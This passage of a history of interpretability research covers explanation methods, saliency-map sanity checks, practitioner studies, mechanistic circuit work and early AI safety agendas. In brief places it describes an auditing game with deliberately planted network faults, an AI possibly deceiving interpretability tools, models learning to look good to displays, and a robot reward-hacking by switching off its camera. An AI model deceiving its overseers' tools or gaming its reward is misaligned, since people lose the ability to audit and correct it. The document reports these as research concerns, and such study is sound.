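| Income (tens of thousands) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.96 |
| Debt (tenths of income) | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 0 | −1.2 | +0.60 |

The three values add up to −0.86, the difference between the two scores. But they depend on the comparison. If the average income were 25,000, A's income would count in A's favour, with a value of +0.24. A neural network has no single weight for each input, so software has to estimate the values by trying many combinations of inputs.

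One company, which Bhatt and colleagues call Organization A, used Shapley values to explain credit models. Before a lender launched a model, its risk analysts checked that the model relied on the same inputs a person would. Support staff could also turn the values into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An applicant could learn from such an explanation that income made up 47% of the decision, but not what income would have been enough. The company was not yet showing these explanations to applicants.

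Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations. Five were for engineers, the others were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none were for the people the decisions affected. One insurer, for example, wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out a few very unusual drivers who had influenced everybody's price. Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private data, or wanted an expert to check each one first. Some executives promoted explanations to satisfy their company's AI principles, and the work sometimes became a formality.

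*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which followed a workshop with the Partnership on AI, likewise concluded that developers used explanations for debugging and that little of the research had reached users or regulators.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

When the input is a photograph, each pixel gets a score, and the scores form a picture called a saliency map or heatmap. The engineer whose program mistook a horse in pyjamas for giraffes could use one to see whether the pyjamas caused the mistake. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If the score for a label is 3 × the first pixel + 0.5 × the second, the first pixel gets 3 on the map and the second gets 0.5.

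Another company in the interviews, Organization B, analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector responded to the mouth. They also trained a detector for raised cheeks, and its heatmaps highlighted the mouth too, since people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. A test on similar videos could easily miss this fault. The engineers could examine heatmaps for one video at a time, but found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames.

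In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They made a map for a photograph, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made another. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the trained network learned. They randomised a large image classifier in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and ran the same test on small networks that recognised digits and clothes.

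In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network. It memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their correct labels should look very different for this network.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in the pixel | Passed |
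| GradCAM | Importance of its region, taken from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's brightness | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Like gradient × input, but with gradients from many faded versions of the image | Mixed |

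A row of four pixels shows how a result can be mixed. Their brightness is 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, as in a thin slice of a white digit on black. Suppose the trained network's gradients are 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each by the brightness gives 0, 0.36, −0.24 and 0. With random weights, the gradients might be −0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0, −0.45, 0.32 and 0. The signs have reversed, so the two maps differ on which pixels support the label. But many displays show only the size of each score, so both maps would highlight the same two pixels and a viewer would see the digit in either one.

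Guided BackProp was popular partly because it produces crisp, attractive pictures. Adebayo and colleagues found that these pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. An engineer who sees a bird's outline in the picture may conclude that the network is looking at the bird, even though the same outline would appear if the network had learned nothing. Other researchers had already used Guided BackProp in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

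The test also applies to the cheek detector. A mouth has strong edges, so a method that mostly traces edges would highlight it whatever the network had learned. Before concluding that the detector was at fault, the engineers would need to see the map change when they randomised the detector's weights.

Later researchers questioned whether the failed methods had been tested fairly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that most of the test images had a single object in the middle, which a good method might highlight for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore paired photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided BackProp passed this test because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. *Shortcomings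 of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) added that some results may have come from ignoring whether scores were positive or negative.

Neither paper disputes that an explanation should change when the model does. The paired photographs show that Guided BackProp can depend on the network, but someone who applies it to an ordinary photograph still cannot tell whether it did. Researchers have kept using the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to programs that locate objects in a picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still describes them as a response to methods that ignore the model.

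### How data scientists read the charts

An explanation that depends on the model can still mislead someone who misreads it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. They gave each participant a model, trained on 1994 American census data, that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The exercise included six deliberate problems that other data scientists had described as common.

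| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The data was from 1994, but the question was about today | 10 of 11 |
| 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
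| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed between two and three problems on average, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or doubt. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a large spike in the predictions at age 38. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

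Six of the 11, including this participant, used a generalized additive model, the kind of readable model Caruana had used for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, a tool that calculates Shapley values, to explain a black-box model made of many decision trees. The spike was easy to see in the readable model's curve for age, but users still had to recognize it as suspicious. Doctors had known to question the asthma rule, but these data scientists had less reason to doubt that 38-year-olds earn well.

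Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They gave about half of them charts with the input names swapped, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these false charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion about it and did not rate it less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it ready. Those with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings.

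Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score in the chart explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for the chart of the whole model. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers, which is like reading the −0.96 for applicant A's income as A's total score. People using the readable model answered more questions correctly and found the work less tiring than those using SHAP. Caruana, who had long argued for such models, was one of the researchers, but the team had published its planned comparisons before analysing the data.

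### Trust between colleagues

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, health care, transport and social media. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. They started with people they knew in industry who had dealt with interpretability, then asked them to suggest others. People chosen this way were likely to care about the subject, so the study is better evidence of what practitioners wanted than of how many wanted it.

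A data scientist working on models for intensive care said, "I don't think we can get away with providing a black-box model." She thought doctors would not use a model without an explanation. At a bank, sales staff wanted to know why the model had refused a loan so that they could get the next application approved. An engineer who stopped an oil pump because a model predicted a failure would have to justify the cost to a manager. In each case, the practitioner needed to persuade somebody else. Hong and colleagues concluded that interpretability was often about trust between people in a company as well as trust in a model.

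Much of the work on interpretability happened before a model existed. Model builders asked doctors or business analysts which inputs made sense. In banking, some also worked with compliance staff on a document explaining what each input meant and why using it would not break the law. Later, builders compared new versions of the model with old ones and looked for the causes of faults, which might be in the surrounding software. They said existing tools gave them little help with either task.

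Many interviewees had tried popular explanation methods and felt uneasy about them. LIME, for example, makes small random changes to one case, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula to the results. One data scientist called it "highly volatile", because a different set of random changes could give a very different explanation. Organization A had found that LIME's explanations were often counterintuitive.

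The head of machine learning at an internet company, who oversaw more than 50 models, preferred to give users guarantees. Her team could train a model that scored students so that better grades or a better law school admission test result never lowered the score. Users then knew that this held for every possible applicant, without having to understand the rest of the model. The pneumonia team could have used a similar restriction to stop asthma from lowering a patient's predicted risk, but only if they had already known about the problem.

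Like Norvig, she doubted that people explained their own decisions any better than models did. A design manager worried that if enough colleagues said they trusted a system, others would build on it, and the company would end up with assumptions resting on assumptions.

### Poking and prodding outside the large firms

For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and small companies but also at two publicly listed firms, a city government and an investment fund. They recruited participants through cold emails and personal contacts, and asked about machine learning work in general. Several companies declined, saying they "don't do ML", though some of them advertised it.

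These interviewees were more relaxed about black boxes than those Hong and colleagues had met. Many said they did not mind using one if it seemed unlikely to cause harm. Several thought they could understand a model well enough by varying its inputs and examining the outputs. One said, "You can poke and prod black box models, right?" When a shopping company's recommendation model, trained to get more clicks, began to suggest blurry pictures and strange content, the team probed it more thoroughly.

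The studies chose their participants differently, which probably explains some of the contrast. Hong and colleagues looked for people who had already struggled with interpretability, and many of them worked in banking or medicine, where someone could demand a reason. A blurry picture of a dress does little damage, so a shopping company can discover its model's faults by trial and error.

But some judgments of low risk were questionable. A manager at a medical diagnostics startup thought explanations were unnecessary because a clinician made the final decision. He considered the risk small because a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth replied that the patient might disagree, and that people often defer to a model even when they would do better alone.

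Money also limited what small firms could do. A startup that analysed videos of dogs retrained its model whenever it collected more data, and performance sometimes dropped for no obvious reason. It could not afford to train several versions and keep the best, as a richer company could. Explanation tools were expensive too, because someone had to design a way to present the results for each kind of data.

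A few interviewees wanted explanations. A pet care company tried LIME and found it did not help its users. A consulting firm gave its customers Shapley values to increase their trust, although it knew the customers could not interpret them. A property company had stopped using other firms' models because it could not inspect them when something went wrong. No interviewee worried about having to provide explanations under European data protection law, even though many used black-box models.

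### Expectations and practice

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large survey of people who had published AI research, 912 of whom were asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought this more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance of 10 to 40%. On a related question, the median respondent saw an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Opinions may have changed since the survey in 2023, and researchers who did not expect explanations soon might still have wanted them.

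The interviews and the survey of data scientists came earlier, and few if any of the participants were building the largest models of the time. Bhatt and colleagues described systems that scored loans, priced insurance and moderated posts, though they thanked people at Microsoft, IBM and Baidu. Kaur and colleagues used a table of census records. A large language model has no short list of named inputs to show in a chart, and the engineers training one may have had different needs.

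People may also act differently under a deadline than they say they do in an interview. Hong and colleagues' interviewees said they investigated models carefully before trusting them, yet most of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed were ready to approve a model with faults visible in its charts. The survey was an online exercise for a $20 gift card, and respondents might have taken more care at work. It is still the best evidence in this section of how practitioners used explanations, because the interview studies relied on people's own accounts.

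Many practitioners in these studies wanted to understand a model well enough to find its faults or defend its decisions to a colleague, and some of the sharpest criticism of explanation methods came from researchers at Google and Microsoft. The studies therefore do not support the idea that the profession was indifferent, but few practitioners asked for a full account of how a model worked. Many were content to test a model's behaviour when mistakes seemed to have minor consequences, and some accepted an explanation as reassurance without being able to understand it.

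## Interpretability research as reverse engineering, 2013 to 2020

A small group of researchers wanted a full account of how a model worked. They tried to recover the steps of a trained network's calculation from its weights, much as an engineer works out what a program does without its source code. This research later became known as mechanistic interpretability.

### Tracing a response back to the photograph

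An early subject of interpretability research was the Toronto network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that there was still little insight into how such networks worked, which they called "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint. They added that without understanding a network, people could improve it only by trial and error.

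An engineer can display each of the first layer's filters as a small coloured picture, because these filters multiply pixels. Filters in later layers multiply the outputs of earlier filters, so their numbers do not make a picture. To inspect these later filters, Zeiler and Fergus put a photograph through the network, chose one strong response in a layer and set every other response in that layer to zero. They then carried the chosen response back through the earlier layers, using the same filters in reverse, until they reached the pixels.

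Some steps on the way up lose information. Pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so 1, 7, 2 and 3 become 7. Zeiler and Fergus recorded where the 7 had been, put it back there on the way down and filled the other places with zeros.

They did this with the nine photographs that activated each filter most strongly. Second-layer filters responded to corners and coloured edges, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer filters to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some fifth-layer filters responded to whole objects, such as keyboards. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

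The pictures also suggested which part of the Toronto network to improve. Many of its first-layer filters picked up either very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between, and the second layer showed artefacts because the first-layer filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank these filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. Averaging five networks of the new design gave an error rate of 15.3%, against 16.4% for five of the old. The new design also applied the first-layer filters at about four times as many positions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

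In another test, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the network's output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the classification changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer was to lettering, but covering a wheel affected the classification more. Knowing what activates a filter most strongly therefore does not show how much that filter matters to the network's decision.

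*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the earlier tracing method gave no sharp, recognisable structure in the higher layers of a network without pooling, and proposed Guided BackProp as a replacement. Guided BackProp's attractive pictures later turned out to resemble the output of an edge detector.

### Drawing what a unit detects

Tracing backwards needs a photograph to start from. Feature visualisation builds an image from scratch, by searching for the input that most excites a chosen unit. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) compares the search to training, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives a simple version of the goal, here applied to any unit:

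value of an image = the unit's activation − λ × the sum of the squared pixel values

The activation is the number the unit produces. A pixel value of zero means average brightness, so the second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If a unit reads three neighbouring pixels with weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and λ is 0.5, the value rises fastest when each pixel moves in proportion to its weight minus its current value. The search starts from a uniform grey and moves each pixel by half of that difference at every step.

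| Step | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 0.75 | −0.38 | 1.13 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 0.88 | −0.44 | 1.31 |
| Limit | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The image becomes a bright stripe between two dark ones, the pattern the unit detects. Without the penalty, the stripe would keep getting brighter. For a unit this simple, the search only copies the weights. In a deep layer, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the software has to recalculate every pixel's effect at each step.

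On a real network, this search tends to produce speckled noise. It resembles the search Szegedy and colleagues used to make adversarial examples, and it finds the same weakness, because tiny changes to many pixels add little to the penalty.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described ways to suppress the noise. They studied GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), an image classifier from Google. In one demonstration, they started from random noise and looked for an image that would activate unit 11 in one of the classifier's middle layers. At each step, with their usual settings, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again. They then calculated how to change the image so that the unit would respond a little more. They repeated this 2,560 times. Slides from an MIT course reproduce the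 starting noise and the image after 4, 48 and 2,048 steps.

The random shifts work because fine speckle has to line up exactly with the network's weights. If a pattern alternates between bright and dark at every pixel, moving it by one pixel puts each bright spot where a dark one should be. A shape 20 pixels wide changes only at its edges. The search therefore keeps the larger shapes, but this means the researchers have decided in advance what a reasonable image looks like. Some groups also used a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the images realistic. Olah and his co-authors warned that it may be unclear which parts of such an image come from the network under study.

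Another method is to look through real photographs for the ones that strongly activate a unit. These show what the unit responds to in practice, but when features often occur together, it is hard to tell which one the unit is responding to. Optimising an image avoids this problem because the search adds only what raises the activation, but the result may show only one of the things the unit responds to. For one unit, the search produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

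### From pictures to explanations

A picture of what each unit detects does not explain why a network gives a particular answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined feature visualisation with attribution, the kind of scoring behind saliency maps. They objected that saliency maps score single pixels, which mean little alone. They scored features inside the network and labelled them with the visualisations, so a user could ask how much a floppy ear had contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever".

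They estimated a feature's contribution to the answer's score by multiplying the feature's activation by the rate at which the score rises with that activation, in much the same way that gradient × input scores a pixel. The result is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the features, but only an estimate when several calculations lie between the features and the score.

GoogLeNet uses tens of thousands of neurons to process a photograph, too many to show anyone. Olah and colleagues grouped neurons that were active together and displayed a handful of groups. The groups were easier to understand, but they left out detail, and the researchers had to recalculate them for every photograph. They admitted that attribution methods were unreliable and that their displays could mislead people. Justin Gilmer, who edited the article for the journal, later helped test saliency maps on networks with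 random weights.

The article also gave reasons for doing this work: confidence about behaviour in the real world, detecting bias and scientific curiosity. It ended with the hope of "enabling meaningful human oversight" and building safe, aligned AI systems, so the researchers themselves stated the connection between interpretability and human control.

### Three claims and a circuit

By 2020 Olah was leading a group at OpenAI called the Clarity team. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study a network as biologists study cells, by examining individual neurons and weights for thousands of hours if necessary. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

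- Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a neuron or to a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

They compared these with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, of which the third turned out to be badly wrong.

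Researchers disagreed even about the first claim. Many accepted that networks detect edges, but some thought that an apparent "ear detector" was probably responding to a texture often found near ears. *Zoom In* therefore began with curve detectors, which fall between edge detectors and ear detectors. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next one started.

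The weights show how the network builds these detectors from simpler curve detectors in the previous layers. Each later detector takes input from the simpler ones at many positions. In a simplified example, one later detector for arches takes input from the left side, top and right side of the arch. At each point, it has a connection with a weight of 1 from an early arch detector and a connection with a weight of −1 from an early detector for curves that bend the opposite way. It adds the weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

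| Image | Early arch detectors (left, top, right) | Early opposite detectors (left, top, right) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arch | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| A straight line touching the top | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An opposite curve touching the top | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.0, 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The positive connections require a curve at each point along the arch. The negative ones cancel weak evidence, and without them the straight line would produce an output of 0.4. In the real network, each pair of detectors has a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights trace the curve when the two detectors have the same orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when the orientations are opposite. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

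Olah and colleagues tested this reading by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later studied the same circuit at greater length. For this small part of the network, an engineer could again say what each main connection did and predict the effect of changing it, as a programmer can with a line of code. But the original also had many small weights whose purpose the team did not know, and the tests did not rule out that some rare image would activate a curve detector for another reason.

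A second circuit, for recognising dogs' heads, runs through four layers. It has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. At each stage, detectors for fur, eyes and snouts feed into larger detectors for the same direction, and each side suppresses the other. A detector for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. At the end, both sides excite a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training produced this arrangement, since the network could have relied on any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. But they also saw more direct connections that bypass the two sides, and *Zoom In* did not yet report the results of editing the weights.

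The third claim had the weakest evidence. The team had seen curve detectors in four well-known networks, including the Toronto network of 2012, but called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim is false, researchers will have to start again with every new model.

### Source code for a program nobody wrote

Olah explained the purpose of this work by comparing networks with ordinary software. In a 2021 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that networks do things "no human knows how to write a computer program to do directly". He said that if a mysterious binary with the same abilities had appeared on the internet in 2012, everybody would have rushed to reverse engineer it. He thought of neurons as the variables in a program and weights as its instructions. Feature visualisation pictures served as names for the variables,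 so a researcher could write "car detector" instead of a layer and a number.

Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, added that programmers turn a goal into source code and then into a binary, while training turns a goal directly into weights. His field tries to produce the missing source code. Karpathy had said that a network does have source code, namely its data and architecture, but he meant what engineers edit to change a program, while Olah meant what they could read to find out how it works. Engineers can change a network by editing a folder of labelled dog photos, but they would learn little about how the network works by looking through it.

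The similar language does not show that Karpathy's essay inspired this research. *Feature Visualization* came out four days before *Software 2.0*, and Olah had worked on visualising networks since at least 2015, when he helped launch DeepDream, the Google program known for its psychedelic pictures. *Zoom In* does cite a 2015 study that Karpathy co-wrote about the inner workings of language networks.

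### Four ways interpretability might make AI safer

The fullest early account of how Olah connected this work to safety is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, published in 2019 by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do anything people can.) Hubinger wrote it after much discussion with Olah but stressed that it was his interpretation. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped for something like "reverse compilation", which would turn a network into code that does the same thing and that people could understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The account gives four ways this could help, in Olah's order of importance.

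Auditing would let developers inspect a model before release and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. The Clarity team practised with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. This is a fair test of whether the tools can reveal a fault that nobody told the auditor to look for, which is what the pneumonia team had needed. But a person had planted these faults, and faults that arise in training may be less tidy. Hubinger also noted that auditing might fail if an AI system was actively trying to deceive the tools.

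Better understanding might also replace trial and error with deliberate design, much as Zeiler and Fergus had used their pictures to choose new filters. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have seen only such bridges may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they find its absence alarming. He accepted that deliberate design would probably also speed up AI progress, but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this.

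Developers could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, penalising it when it reached a right answer for a bad reason. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already warned that such training might teach the model to look good in the display without changing how it decides. Using the tools in training could therefore make them less trustworthy for auditing.

The most unusual proposal was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict data, then study what it had learned, and people would make the decisions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users the model's knowledge of language instead of translations. This approach would leave people in control in a strong sense, but Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents that act for themselves. He mostly relied on the other three proposals.

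All of this depends on whether more capable models can be understood. Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form clear concepts, and still better ones become clearer again. He expected this to continue until about human level, after which models' concepts might be precise but alien to people. His example, that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the Toronto network, is weak evidence for a general trend. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* described InceptionV1's neurons as unusually meaningful and said the researchers did not know why, so something in the network's design may have been the cause. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that transformers, the networks behind chatbots, mixed their features together much more than vision models did.

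### Credit for understanding

Machine learning researchers had little career incentive to do interpretability work. According to Hubinger, universities and companies hired and promoted them mainly for papers that set a record on a standard test, called a benchmark, and less often for proving theorems. A researcher who spent a year explaining an existing network produced neither. Olah hoped to attract researchers who could not afford to train the largest models. He also hoped to persuade neuroscientists and systems biologists to switch fields, because they already knew how to study complicated things that nobody had designed.

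Olah also helped to found Distill, an online journal for clear explanations and interactive diagrams. The founders wanted researchers to be able to publish this kind of article and have universities count it as a paper. Distill (2018) reported that it had published 12 papers, which averaged 23 citations, and had over a million readers. The volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours on an article.

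Distill (2021) announced a pause in July, which became indefinite. The editors were exhausted and no longer believed in the plan. They had decided that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not change their minds because a journal had published it. They also thought the obstacle for authors was the effort and design skill these articles required. Some critics had complained that too many articles were by the journal's own editors. Independent editors handled those submissions, but the complaint shows how small the field was.

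Olah moved from Google Brain, Google's AI research group, to OpenAI between the 2018 article and Hubinger's account. Ludwig Schubert and Shan Carter, who had worked on the 2018 article, were also at OpenAI by the time of *Zoom In*. OpenAI had a stated interest in safety, but safety was already a concern before Olah joined. The 2018 article had mentioned safety and oversight, and Olah had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while at Google. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped start Anthropic.

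### Chosen examples, mixed neurons and scale

In his 2023 talk, Olah recalled a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit", though published objections were more specific.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) pointed out that interpreting visualisations is subjective and that the people who judge the pictures are usually the ones who invented the method. Hand-picking examples makes this worse. *Feature Visualization* shows several random combinations of neurons that seem to have a meaning and says that the researchers picked them for that reason, but a reader cannot tell from the pictures how many other combinations seemed meaningless. Curve detectors were a favourable case too, since anyone can draw a curve and check the answer.

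*Zoom In* argued that claims about a circuit can be refuted, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. This argument is good for the curve detectors, which the team rebuilt by hand, but weaker for the dog-head circuit. The team also acknowledged concerns that the work was too qualitative. They correctly replied that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too, but many qualitative observations have led nowhere.

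Neurons with several unrelated meanings were a more serious problem. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings, and nobody can interpret that weight in isolation.

The team found a clue to why this happens. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, which combines windows above with wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it let a network store more features than it has neurons. Suppose three neurons each detect one breed, so that the first breed gives 1, 0, 0, while a car gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A later layer can separate them with two formulas, where a negative result again counts as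 zero:

car = first + second + third − 1

first breed = first − second − third

A car scores 0.5 on the car formula and 0 on the breed formula, while a dog of the first breed scores 0 on the car formula and 1 on the breed formula. Three neurons can therefore represent four features, as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. A photograph with both produces activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formulas then return 1.5 for the car, three times what they should, and 0.5 for the dog, half what they should. Someone who inspected only the first neuron would call it a dog detector and be right most of the time.

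Size was another problem. In 2021 Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a sympathetic review of the Clarity team's work, judged that researchers were "nowhere near" an exact understanding of a whole system.

Olah agreed that this was the main weakness of the approach but had several reasons for optimism. Patterns recur, so a researcher who understands one curve detector largely understands the whole family, whose weights are rotated copies. Large groups of neurons may have a structure of their own, as tissues do in a body. If the stakes were high enough, society might also pay many people to inspect neurons. But each of these helps only if researchers can tell which features they are looking at, and by 2023 Olah thought the research's value for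 safety would "rise or fall" on the problem of superposition.

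## Safety researchers divide over learned systems, 2013 to 2020

Olah wanted people to learn to read the networks that training produced. Other safety researchers had at first hoped for systems that were readable from the start. As deep learning spread, some accepted that powerful AI would probably be a trained network, and worked on how to train and supervise it. Others, mostly at MIRI, looked for a replacement for the training method.

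### An early preference for systems people can inspect

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a bank that uses machine learning to approve mortgages. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its program cannot see anyone's race, but the program's approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When someone submits ten equally qualified test applications, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

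They wrote that if the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it discriminates. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, which links named variables by probabilities, an auditor might discover that it penalises people who once lived in poor areas. The ten test applications would reveal the discrimination in either case, but with a readable model the bank could also see what to change. Norvig later said of audits in general that they can reveal discrimination whichever kind of model is used.

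The book containing Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter came out in July 2014, but the text was public by 2011, when the blogger Pendleton (2011) discussed it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. That was a year before the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest, so the preference for transparent methods was not a reaction to deep learning's success.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected more general AI to pose a harder problem. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, because a program limited to moves they could think of would have played no better than they did. They could only be confident that its moves would tend to win. For an AI that acts in many areas of life, nobody could check its behaviour in every situation, so engineers would likewise have to verify "what the system is trying to do", which is much harder than reading a loan rule.

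In MIRI's 2013 survey of transparency, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, set out what he called "one common view", that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones but less widely used. This view suggested that people who cared about safety should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods easier to understand.

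Muehlhauser doubted parts of this view himself. He asked whether 100,000 logical rules would still be readable, and pointed out that a user can at least query a Bayesian network of that size for the probability of a given statement, which may not be possible with the rules. He also wondered how much transparency depends on the display. In one of his examples, an unclear display on the warship USS Vincennes contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. MIRI's survey therefore supported transparency more than any one kind of program.

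### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, whom Muehlhauser had thanked for comments, later helped write one of the first research agendas for the safety of modern machine learning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

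| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
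| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

In the first two cases, the designers have given the robot the wrong objective. In the third, they know the right objective, but it is impractical to check the robot's work against it often. The last two can happen even with a correct objective, because the robot is still learning or because it learned in a setting too different from the one where it is used.

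Most of the proposed remedies change the objective or the training. To prevent side effects, for example, designers could penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would also try to stop people from moving things. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. This works better, but it fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing could mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem, but a designer could work on it without knowing what any weight in the robot's network did.

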